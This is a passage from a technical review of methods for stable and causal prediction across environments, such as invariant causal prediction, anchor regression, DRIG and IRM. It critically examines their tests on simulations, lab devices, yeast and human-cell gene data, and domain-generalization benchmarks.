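| Causal function | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best λ depends on the goal. It is 0 for prediction without any change, 100 or 500 for recovering the causal function, and 5,000 for prediction under the worst of the three changes. An analyst with data from a single distribution can measure only how well a fit predicts without any change.

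Increasing λ until the fit stops changing also fails for the network. It would have worked in the linear design, where even a penalty of a million did no harm, but a penalty of 10,000 leaves the network further from the causal function than no penalty does. Both designs had 2,000 records, so a value of λ that suits one model can't be carried over to another, even when the sample size is the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that chance differences in the sample penalty, the network's limited flexibility and imperfect training may all contribute to the increase in distance.

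Every positive λ lowers the error after each change, compared with the ordinary fit. But after either reversal of sign, guessing the average of Y would do better than the network at every λ. The network beats the average only when the noise triples and λ is moderate. For example, its error is then 1.19 at λ = 100. So the penalty helps in this design, but it doesn't produce a predictor that is safe to use after the effect changes.

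### Comparison with anchor regression and DRIG

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with anchor regression and DRIG on the linear design. They added an anchor with the values −1, 0 and 1, which shifts X2 by 0.3 per unit. Each method used the penalty that gave it the lowest average worst-case error on the test data, so the results reflect ideal tuning. Over 100 runs, the distance from the causal coefficients averaged 0.86 for ordinary regression, 0.80 for DRIG, 0.37 for anchor regression and 0.05 for synthetic environments, which did not use the anchor. Computing the penalty separately for each value of the anchor reduced the distance for synthetic environments to 0.035.

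The weak anchor handicaps the two methods that rely on it, and so does the range of penalties, which stopped at γ = 100. With unlimited data, anchor regression would be 0.31 from the causal coefficients at that value, but only 0.04 away at γ = 1,000. A larger γ would help less in a sample of 2,000, because it also amplifies sampling error.

The anchor changes only an average, so DRIG and anchor regression would give the same result with unlimited data. DRIG's much larger error therefore probably comes from sampling noise, which affects comparisons of squared errors more than comparisons of averages.

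None of these three designs has a hidden confounder, so they test whether the method can ignore an effect of Y, but not whether it can correct a slope such as the 4 in the schooling example.

### Cross-validating stability when Y shifts

The example in which a direct shift in Y pulled the stable coefficients away from the causal ones comes from a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues. The first environment has a hidden cause H:

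- X1 = H + noise
- Y = X1 + H + noise
- X2 = −Y + noise

H and the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The second environment adds random shifts to X1, X2 and Y, where the shift in Y has mean 3 and variance 4. The causal coefficients are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

As γ grows, the estimates approach 0.44 and −0.92. These limits come from a finite sample; those calculated from the equations are 0.59 and −0.90. Someone who read the estimates as causal effects would expect increasing X2 by 1 to lower Y by about 0.9, but it would not change Y.

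Cross-validation on the convex risk difference can't correct this. If both distributions were known exactly, the stable coefficients would score 0, pooled regression about 0.28 and the causal coefficients about 11.9. The procedure would therefore rank even pooled regression above the causal coefficients, and more data would make that ranking more certain. In the simulation, it selected γ = 9.2.

The shift in Y alone causes the failure. Without it, the same equations give stable coefficients of exactly 1 and 0, even though H is hidden. But an analyst who sees only X and Y in two environments cannot directly tell whether something also shifted Y.

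In another of their simulations, the two environments have different causal structures. X2 is an effect of Y in the first, but in the second it is one of Y's causes and raises Y. Cross-validation chose γ = 1.9, and the estimates approach 1.27 for X1 and −0.19 for X2. The coefficient for X2 is therefore negative, although X2 raises Y in the only environment where it affects Y. Berarducci and colleagues present both cases as examples of stable prediction without a causal meaning, which fairly describes what the method guarantees.

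They also ran two simulations in which X1 causes Y, Y causes X2 and nothing shifts Y. In the first simulation, environment 1 disturbs the predictors more than environment 2 does in every direction. In the second, each environment shifts a different predictor. The estimates approached the causal coefficients in both simulations. Anchor regression's estimates did not when it was run on the second simulation with the environment as its anchor. Two environments provide only one difference in averages, which gives one equation for two coefficients. Many pairs of coefficients satisfy that equation, and anchor regression picks the pair that predicts best, which gives some weight to X2 even though X2 is an effect of Y.

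### Unit tests for invariance methods

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed simulations to expose weaknesses in invariance methods rather than to match any one method's assumptions. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. Each has five stable and five unstable features, three environments and 10,000 records per environment:

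- In the regression test, the stable features are causes of Y and the unstable ones are its effects. The variance of the noise in Y differs between environments.
- In the cow and camel test, the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases. The animal's own features identify it perfectly but are a hundred times smaller in scale, so a classifier needs large coefficients to use them.
- In the small-margin test, the stable features separate two classes only slightly. The unstable ones separate them widely, but in a different direction in each environment.

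Each test also has a scrambled version, in which every input is a mixture of all ten features. To score a method, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the unstable features among the test records, so that these features carry no information about Y. They compare the methods with an oracle trained with the unstable features shuffled too.

No method passed every test. On the regression test, the mean squared error averaged over the three environments was 10.4 for the oracle, 13.4 for ordinary fitting and 11.2 for the practical version of IRM. AND-mask, which updates a model only in directions that reduce the error in most environments, reached 10.6. A method that aligns the gradients of the environments did worse than ordinary fitting, at 17.5. On the cow and camel test, every method misclassified 40% to 50% of the animals, while the oracle made no mistakes. Ridge-type penalties would make this test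 harder, because they discourage the large coefficients that the stable features need.

The changing noise in the regression test would also make invariant causal prediction and causal Dantzig fail, though Aubin and colleagues ran neither. Causal Dantzig requires a certain product to be constant, but for an effect of Y this product grows with the variance of the noise. IRM can still work when the noise changes, which helps explain why it came close to the oracle here.

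Tuning may explain some of the failures. For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. The unstable features still predict Y in those data, so this choice favours settings that rely on them, just as ordinary cross-validation does. The published errors therefore don't show whether a method had no good setting or had one that was rejected during validation.

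More environments helped on some tests. With five unstable features, IRM and AND-mask came close to the oracle on the small-margin test once there were about six environments. With that many environments, no single linear boundary based on the unstable features works in all of them, which agrees with the theory of Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski. Scrambling the inputs did not hurt IRM on this test, but AND-mask failed on the scrambled inputs. On the cow and camel test, ordinary fitting still did better than both methods.

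## Tests against known or measured causal effects

Real systems are harder tests than simulations because they may not satisfy a method's assumptions, but their true causal effects are difficult to know. Some researchers build a device themselves, so they know what affects what. Others argue that a dataset has no hidden confounder, or intervene on a system and measure what changes.

### A light sensor with a known confounder

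Janzing tested ConCorr, his correction for confounding, on a device that he and Schölkopf built for their 2018 paper. A webcam captures a 3 × 3 pixel image, a laptop displays it, and a light sensor in front of the screen measures the brightness. The nine pixel values are the predictors X, and the sensor reading is Y.

The confounder is a random voltage that drives two LEDs. One LED, in front of the webcam, changes the pixel values, and the other, in front of the light sensor, changes the sensor's reading. The pixels and the reading therefore vary together partly because of the voltage, not only because the screen lights the sensor.

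Janzing and Schölkopf recorded the voltage, so they could regress the sensor reading on both the pixels and the voltage. The experiment has no other confounder by construction, so the pixel coefficients are causal if the relation is linear. Hiding the voltage turns the same measurements into a confounded dataset with a known β. The confounding strength ranged from 0 to 1 across the twelve cases that Janzing used.

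He scored the estimates on the same scale as in his simulations, where 0 is a perfect estimate and 0.5 is the error from ignoring X. In three cases, cross-validation had an error of about 0, and ConCorr did not increase it. In the other nine, ConCorr clearly reduced the error three times and was never worse than cross-validation.

This is encouraging, but twelve cases are few. If clear changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, all three would still be improvements one time in eight. In two cases, both methods had an error of about 1. Ignoring the image would have halved that error, so ConCorr failed where the confounding was strongest.

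The device departs from ConCorr's assumptions in ways that the simulations did not. It has one hidden cause instead of many. An LED can only add light, so the voltage probably pushes all the pixels and the sensor reading in the same direction rather than in random ones. Janzing and Schölkopf used only nine predictors to avoid overfitting, which is few for a method that averages over many directions. ConCorr often didn't help here, but it did no harm, which is somewhat reassuring given these departures.

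### Wine without its alcohol

Hiding a variable can create confounding in any dataset whose full regression is causal, but such datasets are hard to find. Janzing uses a red wine dataset in which X is 11 ingredients and Y is a score from human tasters. He and Schölkopf believe these data are almost unconfounded, so they treat the coefficients from regressing Y on all 11 ingredients as causal.

Alcohol dominates that regression, and it is strongly correlated with some of the other ingredients. If the analyst drops it, the remaining ten get credit for its effect on taste, and the confounding strength is about 0.8. The errors for the ten coefficients are:

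| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | close to 0.8 |
| Ignoring all ten ingredients | 0.5 |
| ConCorr with ridge | 0.45 |
| ConCorr with the lasso | 0.35 |

Since cross-validation did no better than ordinary regression, overfitting can't have contributed much to the error. ConCorr roughly halved the error, but with ridge it did only slightly better than ignoring all ten ingredients. That may be close to the best that simple shrinkage can do. If the causal and confounding parts of the coefficients are perpendicular, the best single multiplier for all the coefficients is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.44. The lasso did better, perhaps because it can drop an ingredient entirely.

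Janzing first rescaled the ingredients to variance 1. He notes that he and Schölkopf had also needed rescaling to get reasonable estimates of the confounding in these data. They could tell which estimates were reasonable only because they had a value to compare them with. An analyst with a truly hidden confounder would have to choose the scale without such a value.

The benchmark also assumes that the full wine data are unconfounded. Nobody checked this by altering a wine and asking people to taste it again. A winemaker's skill might well be a confounder, since skilled winemakers could improve the taste in ways that also change the measured ingredients.

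The other assumption concerns alcohol and the remaining ten ingredients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

taste = acidity + 2 × alcohol,

and that each additional unit of acidity raises alcohol by 0.5. Adding a unit of acidity then raises taste by 2, because half a unit of alcohol comes with it. The full regression gives acidity a coefficient of 1, which the benchmark would treat as the truth. Regression without alcohol would give 2, the correct effect of adding acidity, and the benchmark would mark it as wrong. So the ten ingredients must not influence alcohol. Janzing states the condition the other way round, as alcohol not influencing them, but by his own general account of hidden variables that influence would simply be another source of confounding.

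### A light tunnel with 53 environments

In 2025, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann described the causal chamber, a more elaborate device designed for testing causal methods. One setup is a tunnel whose full causal diagram is known. An experimenter can adjust the red, green and blue light of a lamp at one end. The tunnel also contains two polarizers, sensors that measure visible and infrared light at three places, and two small LEDs near each of those places.

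Berarducci and colleagues used the tunnel to test their causal regularization, which trades off fit against stability between two environments. They predicted the infrared reading at the second sensor from 17 other variables. Five of these are direct causes: the three colour settings and the two LEDs beside that sensor. The other 12 are the remaining sensor readings and LEDs, the polarizer positions, and the lamp's current.

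The data come from 53 environments, each with a different intervention and 1,000 readings. Berarducci and colleagues treated each of the 1,378 pairs of environments as a separate problem. For each pair, they fitted a curve with three coefficients per variable and chose the penalty γ by cross-validating stability between the two environments. They counted a variable as a cause if its three coefficients together differed from zero at the 5% level.

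Cross-validation chose γ = 0 in 521 pairs, which is just ordinary regression. The averages for the other 857 pairs are:

| | Ordinary regression | Causal regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes found, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Other variables wrongly counted as causes, out of 12 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of claimed causes that are direct causes | 44% | 47.5% |

Causal regularization produces about one fewer false claim for every two problems and finds nearly as many causes. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the reduction in false claims. This p-value is too small, because the 857 pairs share 53 environments and so are far from independent.

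The paper attributes the small gain to the choice of target. The infrared reading doesn't affect any of the other variables, and the data include all five of its direct causes, so the method had no effects of the target to exclude and no hidden confounder to correct for. With enough readings and the right functional form, ordinary regression would give non-zero coefficients only to those five causes.

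A correct test at the 5% level would wrongly count an average of 0.6 of the 12 other variables as causes, but ordinary regression counted 4.3. Although the physics is known, a simple statistical model does not necessarily fit it, and here the fitted curves or the standard errors are probably wrong. The penalty corrected only a small part of the problem.

### Deleting genes in yeast

The best-known test of invariant causal prediction, by Bühlmann, Peters and Meinshausen, uses yeast. Bühlmann describes 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lack a single gene, with each measurement recording the activity of 6,170 genes. The task is to predict which other genes will change in activity when a particular gene is missing, without using data from the strain that lacks it.

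For each target gene, the procedure was:

1. Divide the deletion strains into three groups and set one aside.
2. Treat the 160 ordinary measurements as one environment and the other two groups, pooled, as a second. Leave out any strain that lacks the target gene itself, because that intervention acts directly on Y.
3. Choose ten candidate causes by boosting, which ignores environments.
4. Test every set of up to three candidates for invariance. There are 176 such sets, including the empty one.
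5. If the procedure names exactly one gene as a cause, and the group set aside contains the strain that lacks this gene, look up what happened to the target in that strain.

Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this procedure holds out interventions, so each held-out strain shows the result of a change that the method has not seen.

A prediction counted as correct if the target's activity in the held-out strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this criterion, so random guessing would be right about that often.

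The procedure made eight predictions that could be checked against the deletions, and six were correct. The chance of getting at least six right by guessing is about 1 in 70,000. The competing methods were simple correlation and two methods that infer a causal diagram, one of which also used the deletion data. Each had at most two correct predictions among its eight highest-ranked.

The number of confirmed claims depends on choices in the analysis, such as the threshold in the table. This threshold is the p-value that the best-fitting set had to exceed before the procedure could make a claim, so a lower threshold allows models that fit less well.

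| Invariance test | Candidates chosen by | Threshold | Claims | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled residuals | Boosting | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Pooled residuals | Lasso | 0.1 | 8 | 5 |
| Pooled residuals | Boosting | 0.01 | 21 | 9 |
| Pooled residuals | Lasso | 0.01 | 17 | 8 |
| Chow | Boosting | 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Chow | Lasso | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chow | Boosting | 0.01 | 7 | 6 |
| Chow | Lasso | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |

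Every version does far better than guessing, but with the pooled-residual test, the lower threshold reduces the share of confirmed claims to less than half. This fits the theory, since a model that fits badly may be missing a hidden cause or a curved relation, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

Two of the eight claims in the main result failed, although the researchers had set the error rate so that, if the model were right, the chance of any false claim among all the genes would be at most 1%. The model may be wrong for those genes, but the check is also unreliable because each deletion strain was measured only once. A real effect can miss the cut-off by chance, and a deletion may disturb other parts of the network.

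The check also cannot distinguish direct causes, which the claim is about, from indirect ones. Deleting a gene changes everything downstream of it, so a deletion can confirm only that one gene influences another.

The procedure also makes only eight claims, whereas by the 9.2% figure the data contain more than 800,000 pairs in which a deletion strongly changes another gene's expression. Eight is very few, even though many of those effects are indirect and some are noise. Pooling about a thousand different deletions into one environment makes the effect of any one of them hard to detect. The limit of three genes per set and the restriction to single causes reduce the number of claims further.

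Bühlmann reports a later analysis that ranks predictions by how stable they are. The top five predictions were all correct, as were seven of the top nine. Causal Dantzig, which allows for hidden confounders, also did better than guessing on these data, while the remaining methods did not. A biologist with a budget for ten experiments would find such a ranking useful, even though it gives almost no information about most of the genome.

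### Flowering time from observational data

The yeast procedure used data from other interventions. The problem is harder without such data, as in a study Bühlmann describes of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small plant common in genetics. Stekhoven and colleagues (2012) aimed to predict how knocking out a single gene would change the plant's flowering time. They had measurements of flowering time and the activity of 21,326 genes, all from plants with no genes knocked out.

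Bühlmann sets a modest standard for success. A method that doesn't recover the true effects may still be useful if it predicts the effects of gene knock-outs better than ordinary regression, because a laboratory can use the predictions to choose which genes to test first.

A 2014 reanalysis, *Estimating causal effects with a non-paranormal method*, uses the same kind of data, with 47 samples. To save computing time, it keeps only the 500 to 2,000 genes most strongly correlated with flowering time. It then applies IDA, which infers possible causal diagrams from the pattern of independence among the variables and estimates each gene's effect. Finally, it checks how high nine known regulators of flowering rank.

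Checking predictions against known regulators is a weaker test than running new knock-out experiments. A highly ranked gene outside the nine known regulators is scored as a mistake, although it may be a regulator that nobody has tested. The first step can also discard a real cause if a hidden confounder cancels its effect, leaving little correlation between the gene and flowering time. In the yeast data, where gene deletions could test the predictions directly, two of IDA's top eight predictions from ordinary yeast were correct, which is within the range of random guessing.

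### Suppressing genes in human cells

Two papers from 2026 use a much larger set of interventions, which Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. In each experiment, they suppressed one gene in cells from RPE1, a human retinal cell line, and then measured the activity of many genes in individual cells.

Yang and colleagues predict the activity of one gene, EIF1, from nine others. They have 11,485 control cells, in which no gene was targeted, and 1,865 cells from ten experiments that each suppressed one of these ten genes. The test data come from 50 experiments that suppressed other genes. Yang and colleagues chose the 50 in which ordinary regression fitted to the control cells had the largest errors, following an earlier study by Shen and colleagues.

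They then varied the number of intervention experiments in the training data, using about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives each method's largest mean squared error across the 50 test experiments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

| Intervention experiments in training | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG plus synthetic environments |
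|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With control cells alone (first row), synthetic environments reduce the worst error by a third and do better than ordinary regression with all ten intervention experiments. Adding real interventions hardly helps this method, but DRIG improves a lot and overtakes it once there are five of them.

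But these figures show what each method could achieve with ideal tuning, because Yang and colleagues picked the penalty for each method that gave the lowest worst error on the test experiments. An analyst with only control cells couldn't do that. Ordinary cross-validation would favour a penalty near zero, which would give an error near 1.113.

In this case, an analyst could have chosen any very large penalty. The best penalty was always one of the two largest tried, and making it ten times larger still left the error at 0.740. In the simulation with a neural network, however, very large penalties moved the fit further from the causal function, and an analyst cannot tell from the control cells which of the two situations applies.

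With several intervention experiments, the penalty can be tuned by leaving out one or more environments and choosing the value with the lowest worst-case error on them, as Bühlmann suggests for anchor regression. Yang and colleagues had up to ten experiments that they could have used this way. Doing so would also have made the comparison between methods fairer, because the combined method has two penalties to adjust and the others have one. With all ten experiments, the combined method leads DRIG by only 0.011, about the size of its standard error.

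The choice of test experiments also favours the newer methods, because the 50 experiments are the ones where ordinary regression did worst and a different predictor has the most room to improve on it. This choice is reasonable for someone who wants protection against bad cases, but it doesn't show how often that protection is needed.

Berarducci and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They also predicted one of ten genes from the other nine in RPE1 cells. One training environment was the 11,485 control cells, and the other was 1,120 cells pooled from experiments on four of the predictors. They chose γ by cross-validation on these two environments alone, then tested the result on all 417 experiments they had not used for training.

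| Training cells | Chosen γ | Ordinary regression better | Causal regularization better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | about 75% | about 25% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 23% | 77% |

With the full data, ordinary regression outperforms causal regularization in three out of four experiments, usually by a small margin. In a minority of experiments, causal regularization does better by a larger margin. A method that gives up some fit for stability should behave this way, and most of these experiments evidently don't change the cells enough for the added stability to outweigh the lost fit.

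The reversal with 100 cells per environment is harder to interpret. Berarducci and colleagues attribute it to sampling noise, which hurts ordinary regression more when there are few cells. But a ridge penalty also reduces that noise, and they don't compare their method with one. The gain might therefore have little to do with differences between environments, especially since a larger γ can make the coefficients noisier.

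They also classified, approximately, which test experiments their theory covers. Of the 417, 121 fall within the range of the pooled training data, and another 77 fall within the wider class for which γ = 1.93 guarantees a bound on the error. The remaining 219, more than half, have no guarantee. Some of the largest improvements in the small-sample analysis came from experiments outside the guaranteed class, and the theorem doesn't explain them.

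Neither paper tests a causal coefficient. Nobody knows the true effects of the nine genes on EIF1, so the papers can only measure prediction error in cells where some other gene is less active. That other gene may also act on EIF1, which would change the mechanism that the causal coefficients describe. Those coefficients might then predict badly, and a method that predicts well may not have found them. One of Yang and colleagues' ten training experiments suppresses EIF1 itself. They kept it to match the earlier study, and they call the analysis a stress test rather than claiming that their assumptions hold.

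### Comparing devices with cells

On a device, an experimenter can measure how far an estimate is from β and deliberately vary the confounding. Janzing's twelve cases cover almost the whole range from no confounding to confounding alone, so they show where ConCorr fails. Researchers can't adjust a hidden confounder in a yeast cell, so when one of the eight predictions is wrong, they can list possible reasons but can't tell which is right.

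A method's success on a simple device supports only limited conclusions. The device's builders decide how many hidden causes there are and which variables they affect, and light from two sources adds up. Good results show that the method can work with real sensors and noise, but they give no reason to think that confounding among genes, or among the causes of income, has the form the method assumes.

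Six confirmed deletions out of eight are evidence that the assumptions of invariant causal prediction hold well enough for at least a few genes, because the yeast experiments were not designed to satisfy them. This result supports the existence of effects but does not measure their size. That may be enough for a biologist choosing which gene to delete next, but a government deciding whether to pay for another year of schooling needs to know how large the effect is.

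Only the light sensor and the wine data test the values of causal coefficients estimated from a single observational distribution. The light tunnel could supply many more such tests. If an experimenter hid the lamp's three colour settings from the analyst, the current and the other sensor readings would still predict the infrared reading, because they depend on the same settings. But changing the current or the other readings by hand would not affect the infrared reading. Their correct coefficients would therefore be zero, and an estimate's distance from zero would be its error.

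## Evidence from benchmarks and field data

Most analysts have records from different places, years or groups of people, but cannot build a device or delete a gene to test a predictor. Their best available test is often to fit the predictor in some of these environments and check whether it works in another.

### Schooling data split by distance

Peters and colleagues tried invariant causal prediction on records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The target was whether a pupil earned a bachelor's degree, and the predictors included sex, race, test scores, family income and whether the parents had graduated from college. They split this single dataset into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles.

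Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The empty set failed because the share of pupils who earned a degree differed too much between the two groups. Only two variables had a 90% interval that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

Both findings are plausible but hard to check. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore don't compare their method with others on these data.

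The split also relies on the questionable assumption that distance has no direct influence on the target. A pupil who lives near a college can study without leaving home, which makes a degree cheaper. If that matters, the environments change the target directly, and with enough data no set should pass the invariance test. Since 1,565 sets passed, it seems that either the effect is small or the invariance test is weak. The pupils' test scores may also be a proxy for something unrecorded, such as good teaching, in which case coaching pupils for the test would not produce more graduates.

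The analysis used both groups to find the two variables, so it did not test predictions for pupils in a new setting. Benchmarks can test how well predictions hold in new settings.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image collections. Each collection has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each environment, they trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one left out. The methods included IRM and ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training images. They trained 45,900 neural networks using their software, DomainBed.

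Every method has settings to choose, such as the size of its penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations for each method and hidden environment, and picked the best in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, pooled together
- by leave-one-environment-out cross-validation among the training environments
- by accuracy on images from the hidden environment itself, which they call an oracle and do not consider a valid way to run a benchmark

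The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over all seven collections and for Colored MNIST alone. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour usually agrees with the label in two environments and usually disagrees with it in the third.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all seven | IRM, all seven | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
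| Training environments, pooled | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Hidden environment (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

However Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, no method's average beat that of ordinary training by more than one point. They reported the same result when they extended the comparison to fourteen methods in the published version of the paper. Their ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on the four collections where they made that comparison. They credit a larger network, random changes to the training images, and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains from special methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a weak baseline.

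In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when the oracle is used to choose settings, but the advantage disappears when they are chosen using validation images from the training environments. The 20 combinations included good settings for IRM, but an analyst without data from the hidden environment would not have found them.

Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation did worse than pooled validation, though it ought to help here. Most of the loss comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 69.5 with pooled validation and 68.7 with leave-one-environment-out. Colored MNIST has too few environments for this method. It has three, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. IRM then has nothing to compare, and its validation score is a poor guide to how it will perform when trained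 on both non-test environments.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Each rule makes its own assumption. Pooled validation assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones, while leave-one-environment-out validation assumes that old and new environments are drawn from the same population.

### Do large shifts make ordinary training invariant?

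Zheng and Teng (2026) try to explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, they argue that large differences between the training environments push ordinary training towards the invariant predictor.

The first example is a regression with two predictors, one a cause of Y and the other an effect of Y. The noise in Y has variance 1, and the noise in the effect has a different variance in each environment. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives the effect a coefficient of 1/(1 + v), where v is the average variance of the effect's noise across environments. With three environments whose variances are 1, 2 and 3, the coefficient is 0.33. With thirty environments whose variances run from 1 to 30, it is 0.06, so the fit is close to the causal one.

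The calculation is right, but the explanation is doubtful. A single environment with a variance of 15.5 would give the same coefficient of 0.06 without any shift. The regression gives little weight to the effect because the effect has become a noisy predictor.

The same objection applies to their experiment on Colored MNIST. They trained models on two pairs of environments and tested them in several environments, including one where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

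| Share of training images where colour disagrees with the label | Ordinary training, tested at 10% | Ordinary training, tested at 90% | IRM, tested at 10% | IRM, tested at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 83.6 | 28.3 | 85.2 | 15.2 |
| 10% and 50% | 76.3 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 57.4 |

Ordinary training does much better in the reversed environment when colour and label disagree for 10% and 50% of images in the two training environments than when they disagree for 10% and 20%, because colour predicts the label less well in the pooled data. Ordinary training ignores which environment an image came from, so an equal mixture of 10% and 50% is equivalent to one environment with 30% disagreement. Colour then gives the right label for 70% of the images, while the digit's shape gives it for 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. With the 10% and 20% pair, colour is right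 for 85% and is the better guide. Environments with 0% and 30% disagreement would differ three times as much as that pair, but ordinary training would gain nothing from the difference because both pairs pool to 15%.

So variety helps ordinary training when it weakens the misleading relation in the pooled data. That may well happen in large, mixed datasets, and it would explain some of the DomainBed result. But even in the more favourable experiment, ordinary training did no better than chance in the reversed environment, where IRM beat it by eight points.

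Zheng and Teng also state theorems that bound the share of environments where an estimate is far from the correct function. The bound tightens as the environments differ more. They state the bound for any estimate, which can't be right, because an estimate that ignores the data and is wrong in every environment would violate it. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and they acknowledge that an analyst usually doesn't know how large the shifts are.

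Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, look for the fault in IRM instead. They prove that, for a smooth loss, the IRM penalty in each environment is at most a constant times the total training loss. A large network that fits its training images almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on colour. The problem is worst when the training environments are alike, since the same misleading feature then gives a low loss in all of them. They propose penalties that imitate more extreme environments and report that these outperform other versions of IRM on four image datasets.

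### Known causes against all predictors

Causes are easier to identify in a table of personal records than in images, because each column has a meaning and researchers can look up what is known about it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt used such tables to test the idea behind invariant prediction without relying on any particular algorithm. They sorted the predictors by hand in 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

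One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by race. Nastl and Hardt class four of the dataset's 25 predictors as causal, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" predictors adds those that may both influence diabetes and be influenced by it, such as obesity. Six others, including high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

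For each set of predictors, they trained many kinds of model, tuned them on validation data from the training environments, and tested them in a new environment. In all 16 tasks, using all the predictors gave the best accuracy in both the training and new environments, up to sampling error. The wider causal set came second and the narrow one last.

The causal predictors alone gave lower accuracy, and that accuracy usually fell at least as much in the new environment as it did with broader sets of predictors. The one exception was a hospital mortality task, where the causal model avoided a drop by predicting the most common outcome for almost everyone. In all five tasks where some variables were known to be effects of the target, adding those variables to the causal predictors improved accuracy in the new environment.

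In the eight tasks with enough environments to run IRM and four similar methods, none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the wider causal set. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one. They also tried 500 random subsets of predictors per task, and almost none beat the full set, except in a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly. In that task, dropping the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment, although that skill is surely a cause of the answer.

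This is strong evidence about a common kind of data, but as Nastl and Hardt point out, it doesn't refute the theory, which requires all the direct causes of Y. In the hospital mortality task, the narrow set contains five of the 7,491 predictors. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with the narrow set did little more than predict the majority outcome, so those comparisons mostly show that a handful of causes is too few to predict well.

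Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why the full set of predictors might predict best. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the distribution of Y given all the predictors is the same everywhere. The full set is then invariant, so there is no reason to drop any predictors. Nastl and Hardt also doubt that causal effects are as universal as machine learning researchers tend to assume. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

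None of these tests involves an intervention, so they compare the predictors only as forecasts.

### Three replies

The shift to a new environment may be mild, nothing like the worst case that the causal coefficients guard against. Nastl and Hardt confirmed in simulations that causal predictors perform better only after a strong shift.

A simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes it easy to see how strong. Its simplest version is Y = x + s × r + noise, where x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, and s is 1 in the training data. A model that uses both predictors has an error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new environment. A model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². If the sign reverses, so that s = −1, these errors are 5 and 2, and leaving out r is clearly better. But r has to lose more than half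 its strength before that happens. (Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, although it appears in the equation for Y. Strictly, the simulation shows the value of leaving out an unstable predictor, whether or not it is a cause.)

**Uncertain causal labels.** Machlanski and colleagues also re-examined three of the tabular tasks where the full set of predictors had won by the largest margins. Many of the predictors that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the other predictors, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

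The second possibility seems at least as likely as the first. As in the schooling example with three countries, a slope can change from place to place while the causal effect stays the same. But if experts who consult the literature can't assemble a stable set of causes from ordinary survey data, an analyst who follows the theory's advice will often end up with an unstable predictor. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the study for not checking stability before choosing the causal predictors, but an analyst can only check stability across the environments already available.

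**Benchmarks without reversals.** Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks can't show the benefit of avoiding misleading correlations. If such a correlation reversed in the test environment, the models that relied on it most would do best in the training environment and worst in the test environment. On most benchmarks, however, models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in the test environment. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes a collection of satellite images in which the test images come from later years but the correlations in the training data don't reverse.

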